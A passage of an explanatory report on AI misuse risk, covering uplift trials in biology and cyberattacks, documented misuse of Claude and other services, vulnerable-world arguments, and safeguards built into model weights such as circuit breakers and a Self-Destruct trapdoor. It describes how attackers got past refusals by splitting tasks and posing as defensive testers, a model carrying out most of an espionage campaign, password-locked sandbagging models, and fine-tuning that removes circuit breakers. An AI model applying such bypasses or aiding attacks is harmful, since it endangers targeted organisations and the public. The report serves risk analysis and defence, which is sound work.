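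Developers have mostly decided on safeguards without waiting for such evidence. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that small trials of planning by novices, which showed notable uplift, contributed to that decision. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

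Both companies acted because they lacked proof that their models were safe, which seems reasonable given how long that proof takes to get. METR notes that until 2025, a company could point to tests on which its models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so the results no longer offer reassurance, and a trial like Active Site's takes much longer than the days or weeks between the end of training and release. A developer can still strengthen a hosted model's safeguards after release, but not those of an open-weight model.

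A developer may also judge a release by comparing it with a rival model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam helped novices write a dangerous biological plan better than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant. Reflection used it as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds beyond what is already available.

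Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but it can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If ten successive models each improved an attacker's chances by 10% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, yet after the tenth the attacker's chances would be 2.6 times as high as at the start. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as internet access without any AI.

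### What models can do in cyberattacks

The main cyber trial also found modest uplift, at least for models from 2025. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a sequence of tasks, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest attack, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants, but most of the estimates weren't statistically significant.

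Models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding, because the participants gained basic skills or just enough encouragement to carry on. This early help did little to get them through the harder attacks, as the chain model would predict. But the trial probably understates what a bypassed model would add, because half of the participants with models met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

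The operator's skill matters much less when an agent carries out the whole attack itself. AISI tests this in simulated company networks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on attacks with many steps. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level ones.

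A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. AISI reports that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten on the first network. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these figures are weak evidence of which model is better. They do show that two companies had models that could complete a long attack without a person directing each step.

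The simulated networks were small and undefended, whereas a well-run company has people and software watching for intruders. The attacker also started with access to the network, which many criminals would find useful because stolen passwords are widely traded. But OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a working company, in July 2026, so success isn't confined to artificial targets.

The cyber abilities of frontier models have grown faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump.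 RAND's trial used models that predate both, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

Anthropic reported more dramatic results for Mythos Preview. When it announced the model in April 2026, it said it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It initially limited access to selected organisations, largely so that they could repair important software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of this programme at more than $100 million. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. The comparison casts doubt on whether Mythos was exceptional, but if two companies had such a model, attackers could try to bypass the safeguards of either.

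### Documented misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They bypassed the safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company.

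Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, such as approving the move from scouting to attack or deciding what data to take. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

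The model contributed largely labour and speed, which probably let a few people attack more organisations at once. Its share of the work isn't the same as uplift, because a state-backed group could have hired more hackers, and this one relied mainly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

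The attacker in a later case seems to have been much less skilled. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker found devices whose controls were open to the internet and guessed weak passwords, without needing any previously unknown flaw. AI helped the attacker plan, write tools and run the operation on a scale that would previously have required a larger or more skilled team. The attacker generally failed against well-protected targets and moved on.

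The same month, the security company Gambit Security described an attack on Mexican government agencies in which an unidentified person used Claude for about a month to find weaknesses, write attack code and steal about 150 gigabytes of data. Claude's early responses flagged the requests as apparently malicious, but the person eventually got past its refusals. Anthropic closed the accounts involved. Here too, a person chose the targets and kept trying after the model refused, while the model did much of the technical work.

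In the chain model, these attackers gained from help across many steps and from easy repetition. The Amazon case is perhaps the clearest example of uplift, because the attacker's failures against better-protected targets give some idea of what they could do when easy methods failed. The AI services they used let them carry out many more simple attacks but didn't make them an expert, which suggests a limit to the uplift. Newer models can probably do more of the difficult steps themselves.

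### The dispute over marginal uplift

Sceptics accept that models give useful answers but doubt that the answers make serious attacks much more likely. In biology they point first to materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Active Site's trial gave participants a stocked laboratory and tested the tasks separately. A lone novice would have to find a place to work, buy supplies without attracting attention and connect all the steps, so the trial probably overstates their chance of completing a real project.

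The difficulty of getting materials limits an attack only when the attacker doesn't already have them. A student or technician with legitimate access to a laboratory may be nearly certain to get them, which leaves knowledge and skill as the remaining obstacles. Such people are a small part of the public, but they are more likely to succeed than the average novice. Most cyberattacks require no materials beyond a computer and an internet connection.

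The sceptics' stronger argument is about skill. Much of what a good biologist knows is tacit, meaning it comes from practice and is hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire it through hands-on mentorship, and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, offers some support. The group had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s caused no known deaths.

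The laboratory trial supports this argument only in part. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, although the trial's designers had expected that task to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. In the DNA task, wrong advice stopped many participants before they faced much of a test of manual skill. Some of the apparent skill barrier was therefore a lack of correct information, which newer models are better at providing. It is unclear how much of the barrier remains, because nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026.

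Existing tools also weaken the case for uplift. Attackers had search engines, published papers and free hacking software long before they had capable models. A model's advantage can disappear when people already have the right source, as it did in the virology problem for which everyone received the key paper. Attackers can now also use open-weight models, so a bypassed model's uplift should be measured against those too.

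The software used in the Chinese campaign was available to anyone, but someone still had to run it against each target, interpret the output and decide what to try next. A model that does this work lets a small group attempt what once took a large one, even if it provides no new information. This argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, where a person still has to do the physical work unless they have access to automated equipment.

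Defenders also benefit from these models, and in cybersecurity they may benefit more than attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does, and it has internal documents and engineers that the attacker lacks. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this reason. If defenders use such a head start well, a bypass six months later will help attackers less, because many of the flaws it could have exposed will have been fixed.

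But a repair protects only the people who install it. The attacker in the Amazon case succeeded by exploiting weak passwords and exposed controls, which organisations could have fixed without AI. Aguirre and colleagues still recommend patching known flaws, but also warn defenders to prepare for attackers who persist longer because a model keeps helping them. Large technology companies can probably use better models to improve their protection quite quickly, while a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may remain open to attack for years after a repair is published.

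## From single attacks to systemic and existential harm

Documented misuse of AI models has so far hurt particular organisations, and the damage has mostly been limited to them. Warnings about much larger harm assume that an attack by a few people could also affect others far from the original target. Some of the ways this could happen have already occurred without AI. Others are hypothetical, and the largest claims have the least evidence.

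### Systemic, catastrophic and existential harm

Systemic harm spreads because many people or organisations depend on the same thing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. It wasn't an attack. The harm was systemic, but most services recovered within days, and few people would call it a catastrophe.

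Definitions of catastrophic harm differ widely in scale. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and skilled forecasters, defines a major catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, more than 20 million times California's threshold of 50 people.

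A catastrophe does not have to be systemic. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people around one factory, but the harm did not spread further.

Existential harm means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The death of a billion people would not be existential if the survivors eventually recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be, even if it killed few people.

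### Routes from a few attackers to many victims

The expected harm from terrorism is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success does. If AI doubled all three, expected harm would rise eightfold. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses these quantities to consider how conflicts outside the great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. It offers structured judgements rather than measurements, with moderate confidence that AI help with planning will probably make attacks more successful and low confidence that AI could help attackers coordinate.

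A larger pool of capable attackers matters even if nearly all of them fail. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the laboratory trials of novices suggest that models from 2025 only modestly enlarged the pool in biology.

A reusable bypass can give many attackers the same help at once. Their chances of success are then no longer independent, since a universal jailbreak posted online works for everyone who finds it until the developer fixes the model. With open-weight models, the jailbreak may keep working indefinitely because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes, developers cannot recall them. But each of the documented attacks involved a single person or group, so harm from mass reuse is still a prediction.

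A single flaw in widely used software can threaten many targets, and the best evidence for this predates capable AI. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows, but many organisations were slow to install it. Two months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw and stolen passwords to spread from companies in Ukraine to firms around the world, causing damage commonly estimated at $10 billion.

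AI could make this worse by shortening the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw. If half of the computers that are still vulnerable get patched each month, an attacker who takes two months will find a quarter of the original number still open, while one who takes a week will find about 85%. Models can also help defenders write patches faster, but a hospital still has to test a patch and find a safe time to restart its machines.

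Harm that spreads by itself can outgrow the attacker's resources. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 2, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. If R stays at 0.9, one case leads to about ten in total, and the outbreak dies out. Vaccines, isolation and cleaner air lower R, so the danger of a pathogen depends partly on how a society responds. Computer worms follow similar arithmetic. However, an engineer can disconnect a machine or send out a patch within hours, while a new vaccine takes months.

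Damage can also spread between systems that depend on one another. A long power cut stops water pumps, phones and payments, and each failure makes the others harder to repair. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim) discusses whether growing complexity could make civilisation fragile enough for a catastrophic or even existential collapse. If so, an attacker could cause one without an exceptionally destructive weapon, by disrupting a system that many others depend on. Large blackouts show that failures can spread through a region, but a permanent global collapse is only a theoretical possibility.

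### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

An especially wide range of systems depends on encryption. Banks, messaging services and software updates rely on the same few algorithms, whose security rests on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve. An ordinary software flaw affects one product and its maker can repair it, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the algorithm, however well its code is written, and may require replacing the algorithm everywhere.

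On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. These algorithms are designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*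 (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether the findings affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

Official descriptions of the danger differed. On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the findings a serious danger to the encryption of sensitive information. The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be accurate if, for example, an attack needed resources that only a few governments have. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent. The Record (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity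 agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

None of this was misuse, since the companies' own researchers made the discoveries and nobody had to bypass a safeguard. But the episode shows that current models can help find a weakness in something nearly everyone uses, which had previously been speculation. Someone who stole such a model, or got past its safeguards, might be able to make a similar discovery and keep it secret.

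Secrecy probably won't contain the problem for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory could too, and the companies warn that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Other organisations may take much longer to switch. Even a prompt switch doesn't protect old messages, since an attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it until they can decrypt it.

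### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that a discovery of this general kind could be too dangerous for any society like ours to survive. He begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object.

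In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard can't keep the discovery secret. Explaining the danger to other physicists would spread the knowledge, and if he said nothing, they would probably make the discovery themselves. A government could close physics departments, but the people it forced out would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. Banning glass, metal and batteries would be almost impossible. Before long, somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow.

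Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

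- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, including technologies that tempt states to strike first, but "easy nukes" is the closest to misuse by a few people. This vulnerability depends on how destructive an act is and how easy it is to carry out. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could produce a pathogen able to kill billions in the same time, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation, which he thinks would probably last only a few years. A model whose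 safeguards have been bypassed could increase this vulnerability by making a destructive act moderately hard instead of very hard.

The argument that strong prevention is needed once destruction becomes easy relies on ruling out the alternatives. Halting all technological progress would be close to impossible and a disaster in itself. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Restricting materials doesn't work if they are widely available, and keeping information secret doesn't stop others from rediscovering it.

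Halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would also reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person, a hundred or ten thousand, and halving their number prevents it only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, the chance of that is about 6%. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5–10%.

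He concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software scans for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. A state might have to build the system before it knew of a specific danger, because it might get only days or hours of warning.

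Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He also doesn't judge whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. For particular threats, he suggests much narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to everyone. Hosting a powerful model instead of publishing its weights is a similar approach.

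### Objections to the argument

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, though many people in technology claimed this. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

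This is a good reason to doubt that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against a single sudden discovery, which might come without any earlier trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Hanson's data also predate capable AI models. The criminal who broke into more than 600 network devices with AI help worked at a scale that would once have needed more people or skill, but one case doesn't establish a trend, and no deaths are known to have followed.

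Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. One can imagine an unlikely disaster that more government power would prevent, and another that it would cause, and there is no good way to weigh them. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide surveillance partly because it would make lasting totalitarianism more likely. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which is serious for his argument because a permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. He replies that the case for prevention grows with the probability that the world is vulnerable, but this makes the decision depend on a probability nobody can measure.

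Nielsen proposes an opposing "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing stays weak. He takes both possibilities seriously and sees a range of positions between them. He also argues that whether a "recipe for ruin", a simple and immensely destructive method, exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

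Better vaccines, protective equipment and early detection might therefore remove some vulnerabilities without mass surveillance. Bostrom agrees that protective technology can do this, and he favours developing it before dangerous technology, but he doubts that it is enough where attack keeps a lasting advantage over defence. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but eight decades of effort have produced no dependable defence against a large nuclear attack.

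Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous ones and avoid them, instead of treating invention as a lottery. He also suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of the people who wish for mass destruction. If so, heavy surveillance could help produce the people it was meant to catch. His evidence for this comes largely from history and from a novel. The map also raises Szilard's dilemma again, because a good one would help someone looking for dangerous technologies.

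### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues, addresses a narrower question than Bostrom's. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in October 2026. A pre-mortem supposes that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the likely causes. This one examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It covers decisions throughout a model's life, not only the moment when a safeguard fails.

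The Belfer paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Bostrom's hypothesis is much harder to test, because he sets no date by which a black ball must appear. The Belfer predictions can be tested once a major attack happens and investigators learn how the attackers worked. Even then, one attack would be a small sample. Several correct predictions would suggest that the authors understood how such an attack comes about, but wouldn't show how often to expect one.

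The study relies on present evidence about models and safeguards, and its scenarios are illustrations. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports the study's warning that companies must act now. Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the study, has since described in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has built AI into its fighting and daily operations. Her account is evidence that a violent group can adopt the technology, but not that the group can cause a catastrophe with it.

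### Slow adoption and the distance to extinction

Terrorists have usually preferred simple tools. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that they favour cheap, reliable, adaptable technology, and that many feared AI threats remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment will probably be among the most important uses.

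If they are right, focusing narrowly on the worst cases could lead to neglect of more likely attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorism as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also warns that one major AI-enabled attack could bring unpredictable and heavy-handed regulation, so even an attack with few victims could have wide political effects.

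Attackers' past preferences are a weaker guide to their future choices if AI makes a difficult method easy and reliable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, could do far more damage if AI guided it through designing and producing a weapon. No group is known to have used AI in this way. The argument also assumes that knowledge was the main obstacle, which the laboratory evidence only partly supports.

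Defences also change. After WannaCry, Microsoft released a patch for versions of Windows it had stopped supporting. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people changed their behaviour within weeks, and the first vaccines reached the public in under a year. These responses came too late for many people, but they are a strong reason to doubt any forecast that assumes an attacker's early success will continue indefinitely.

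Extinction would require much more than a terrible attack. A pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them despite differences in immunity. It would have to keep spreading while people isolated themselves and governments closed borders. Any survivors would also have to be too few or too scattered to recover. Europe's recovery from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of its population in the fourteenth century, is some evidence of resilience, but we can infer little from a natural disease about one designed to be worse.

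A cyberattack has an even less direct path to existential harm. It could kill many people by shutting down power, water or hospitals for a long time, but engineers would keep trying to restore them, and some communities depend on them very little. To threaten humanity as a whole, it would probably have to set off something else, such as a nuclear war. There is no record of such a sequence from which to estimate its probability, so any confident figure, high or low, would be a guess.

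## Stops built into the model's weights

A stop built into a model's weights would travel with the file, so in principle it could halt a stolen or downloaded copy, which safeguards on a provider's servers can't do. Researchers have been trying to build something like this since at least 2022. Some designs work fairly well against people who can only type requests, but it is much harder to build a stop that still works against someone who has the weights and can change any of them.

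### Circuit breakers

While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called an internal state. Refusal training leaves the internal states that produce harmful answers intact, so a jailbreak can still reach them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to make those states useless.

Their training uses a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. It leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small number of added ones, to reduce this penalty:

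penalty = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖h − h′‖

Here h is the original model's internal state and h′ is the altered model's state for the same text. The first term applies to harmful examples and uses the cosine between the two states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers the cosine, turning the altered model's state away from the one that used to produce the harmful answer. The second term applies to ordinary examples and measures the distance between the two states. Reducing it keeps normal behaviour roughly unchanged. The factor a falls during training while b rises from zero, until the two are equal.

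The altered model may still begin a harmful answer, but the text then breaks down or ends. The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Meta's Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The main drawback was that the altered Llama model refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

A circuit breaker also has to cover the right subjects, so its developer has to anticipate which kinds of harm it should interrupt. When Zou and colleagues trained one on only chemical and biological examples, 1.6% of attacks in that field succeeded, compared with 59% in the cyber field.

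The same paper tested a variant that does halt the model. A small classifier read the model's internal states as it wrote, and when the classifier flagged a harmful one, the software stopped the answer and showed a refusal. In a smaller set of tests on Llama 3, the better version of this classifier cut attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting the states cut it to 3.1%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier. The classifier is separate software, so it would not protect a copy of the weights that someone ran without it.

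Later tests were much less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) repeated one of the original tests with a stronger attack, and success rates rose from 9.6% and 15.7% to 100%. Only someone running the model themselves could carry out this attack, so it matters mainly for open-weight models. Results also depend a lot on how testers configure an attack. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), one configuration succeeded against circuit breakers 2% of the time and another 12%.

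Retraining is a more serious problem. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) found that after fine-tuning, attacks on a model with circuit breakers succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only ordinary refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breakers quickly stopped working even when the retraining was unrelated to dangerous subjects. A company that adapted such a model for its own use could therefore disable the circuit breakers by accident.

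*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), however, gives some evidence that such stops can resist removal. Researchers built a model that showed an ability only when a user gave a password, then added circuit breaking. None of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden ability. But the ability was still there, because the model performed almost normally with the password. The paper claims only that the methods it tested failed, and it cites stronger attacks that have broken circuit breakers elsewhere. Circuit breaking can evidently make an ability hard to reach, but a skilled person with the weights may still be able to recover it.

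### How the Self-Destruct trapdoor works

Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, propose a model that crashes when someone asks it for something harmful. They put the trap in an attention head, one of the many small components that work out how strongly each word in a text should influence the others. A head multiplies the internal state h by two weight matrices, W_q and W_k, to produce lists of numbers known as a query and a key. It then multiplies queries by keys to get scores. The trapdoor changes these two matrices in a single head:

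1. Run harmless prompts through the model and record the internal states that reach the chosen layer. These become the rows of a matrix H. Do the same with harmful prompts to get a matrix H′.
2. Find the directions that the harmless states don't use. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes H as UΣVᵀ and so separates the directions H uses from those it doesn't. The unused directions form a matrix V₀, for which HV₀ ≈ 0.
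3. Compute Z = H′V₀, the part of the harmful states that lies in the unused directions. A second decomposition shows where this part is largest. Keep the top few directions and call them M.
4. Multiply M by a very large number D, and add the result to both W_q and W_k.

The new query is h(W_q + DM), and the new key is h(W_k + DM). The addition should do little to a harmless state, because hM is close to zero, but for a harmful state hM is large and D makes it far larger. Harmful prompts vary a lot, so Katz and colleagues first sort the model's internal states for these prompts into groups and find directions for each group. Eight groups with one direction each worked well.

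The crash happens because the models in the study store numbers in a 16-bit format, BF16, whose largest value is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. A query and a key slightly above the square root of that, about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, each fit in the format, but their product doesn't. For example, 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplied by itself is 4 × 10³⁸, which the chip can record only as infinity. Later calculations with infinity give invalid results, marked "not a number", which spread through the remaining layers. The model ends up with no valid probabilities for the next word, so software that tries to pick one reports an error and stops.

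The factor D sets how sensitive the trap is. If the trap used only one direction, and c were the size of the internal state along it, the score would be roughly (Dc)², which overflows when c exceeds 1.84 × 10¹⁹ / D. For Llama 3.2 1B the team chose D = 10¹⁸, which would put the threshold at about 18. The real trap combines several directions, so its threshold is somewhat different, but choosing D involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and false positives as setting a classifier's threshold.

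Step 2 is a likely source of false positives. The team used 500 harmless prompts, and if each supplies one internal state, those states cover at most 500 independent directions. A state in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 components, so at least 1,548 directions look unused only because no prompt in the sample used them, and another harmless question might.

The model doesn't always stop. If the software always picks the highest-scoring word instead of drawing one at random, the invalid values produce the same symbol repeatedly. Llama 3, for example, prints a row of exclamation marks. Katz and colleagues used this setting so that crashes wouldn't interrupt their experiments. The user gets no harmful text whether the model crashes or repeats a symbol, but a program that relies on the model may receive a string of symbols with no sign that a safeguard has acted.

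Self-Destruct stops a single answer by crashing the model's calculation, which has much the same effect as a refusal. The model's internal state triggers the stop, without a person deciding whether to act. Despite the method's name, the weights stay unchanged, and the next harmless prompt should work normally.

### What the trapdoor stopped and what it cost

The team tested ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters each. They built each trap from 260 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and adjusted it on another 100 of each. They then tested it on 100 prompts from each of four sets of jailbreaks and four sets of ordinary questions. The table averages the results across the four sets of each kind.

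| Model | Jailbreak success, without → with trapdoor | Harmless questions refused, without → with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 3B | 13% → 6% | 0% → 4% | −1 |
| Falcon3 7B | 11% → 7% | 0% → 0% | +18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% → 12% | 0% → 1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% → 6% | 2% → 21% | +4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45% → 8% | 1% → 4% | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% → 2% | 0% → 8% | −4 |
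| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% → 4% | 0% → 13% | −6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15% → 5% | 2% → 4% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15% → 4% | 1% → 1% | +1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% → 2% | 0% → 6% | −4 |

Average jailbreak success across all ten models fell from about 20% to 6%. Katz and colleagues say their method beat every rival defence they tried on every model except Llama 3.2 1B. But their full results show that having the model check each request for harm did better on Falcon3 7B and equally well on Gemma 2 9B. That check needs an extra run of the model for every request, while the trapdoor adds no computation.

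False positives rose from under 1% to about 6% on average, and they varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B refused 36 of 100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Few of the test questions are close to a dangerous subject, so the rate could well be higher for a toxicologist or a security engineer. At 6%, a service that handled a million harmless requests a day would wrongly halt 60,000 of them.

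Accuracy mostly changed by a few points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few questions. Falcon3 7B's 18-point gain is almost certainly an artefact. Its score on one set of science questions rose from 42% to 86%, and adding a safeguard can't have improved its knowledge of science that much. Perhaps the original model gave many answers in a form that the scoring missed.

Most of the jailbreaks were fixed prompts written without the trapdoor in mind. The team also tried an attack that uses the model's own calculations to improve a prompt step by step, but the trapdoor made those calculations invalid, so the attack failed. They did not test an attacker who rewords requests by trial and error until one works, which is how people find many real jailbreaks.

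Fine-tuning also failed. In every configuration the team tried, the corrections that training calculates for the weights were invalid numbers from the first step. This happened even with harmless training data, so the trapdoor would also prevent a hospital or a university from adapting the model to its own work. Many developers choose open-weight models largely because they can adapt them, and few would want to give that up.

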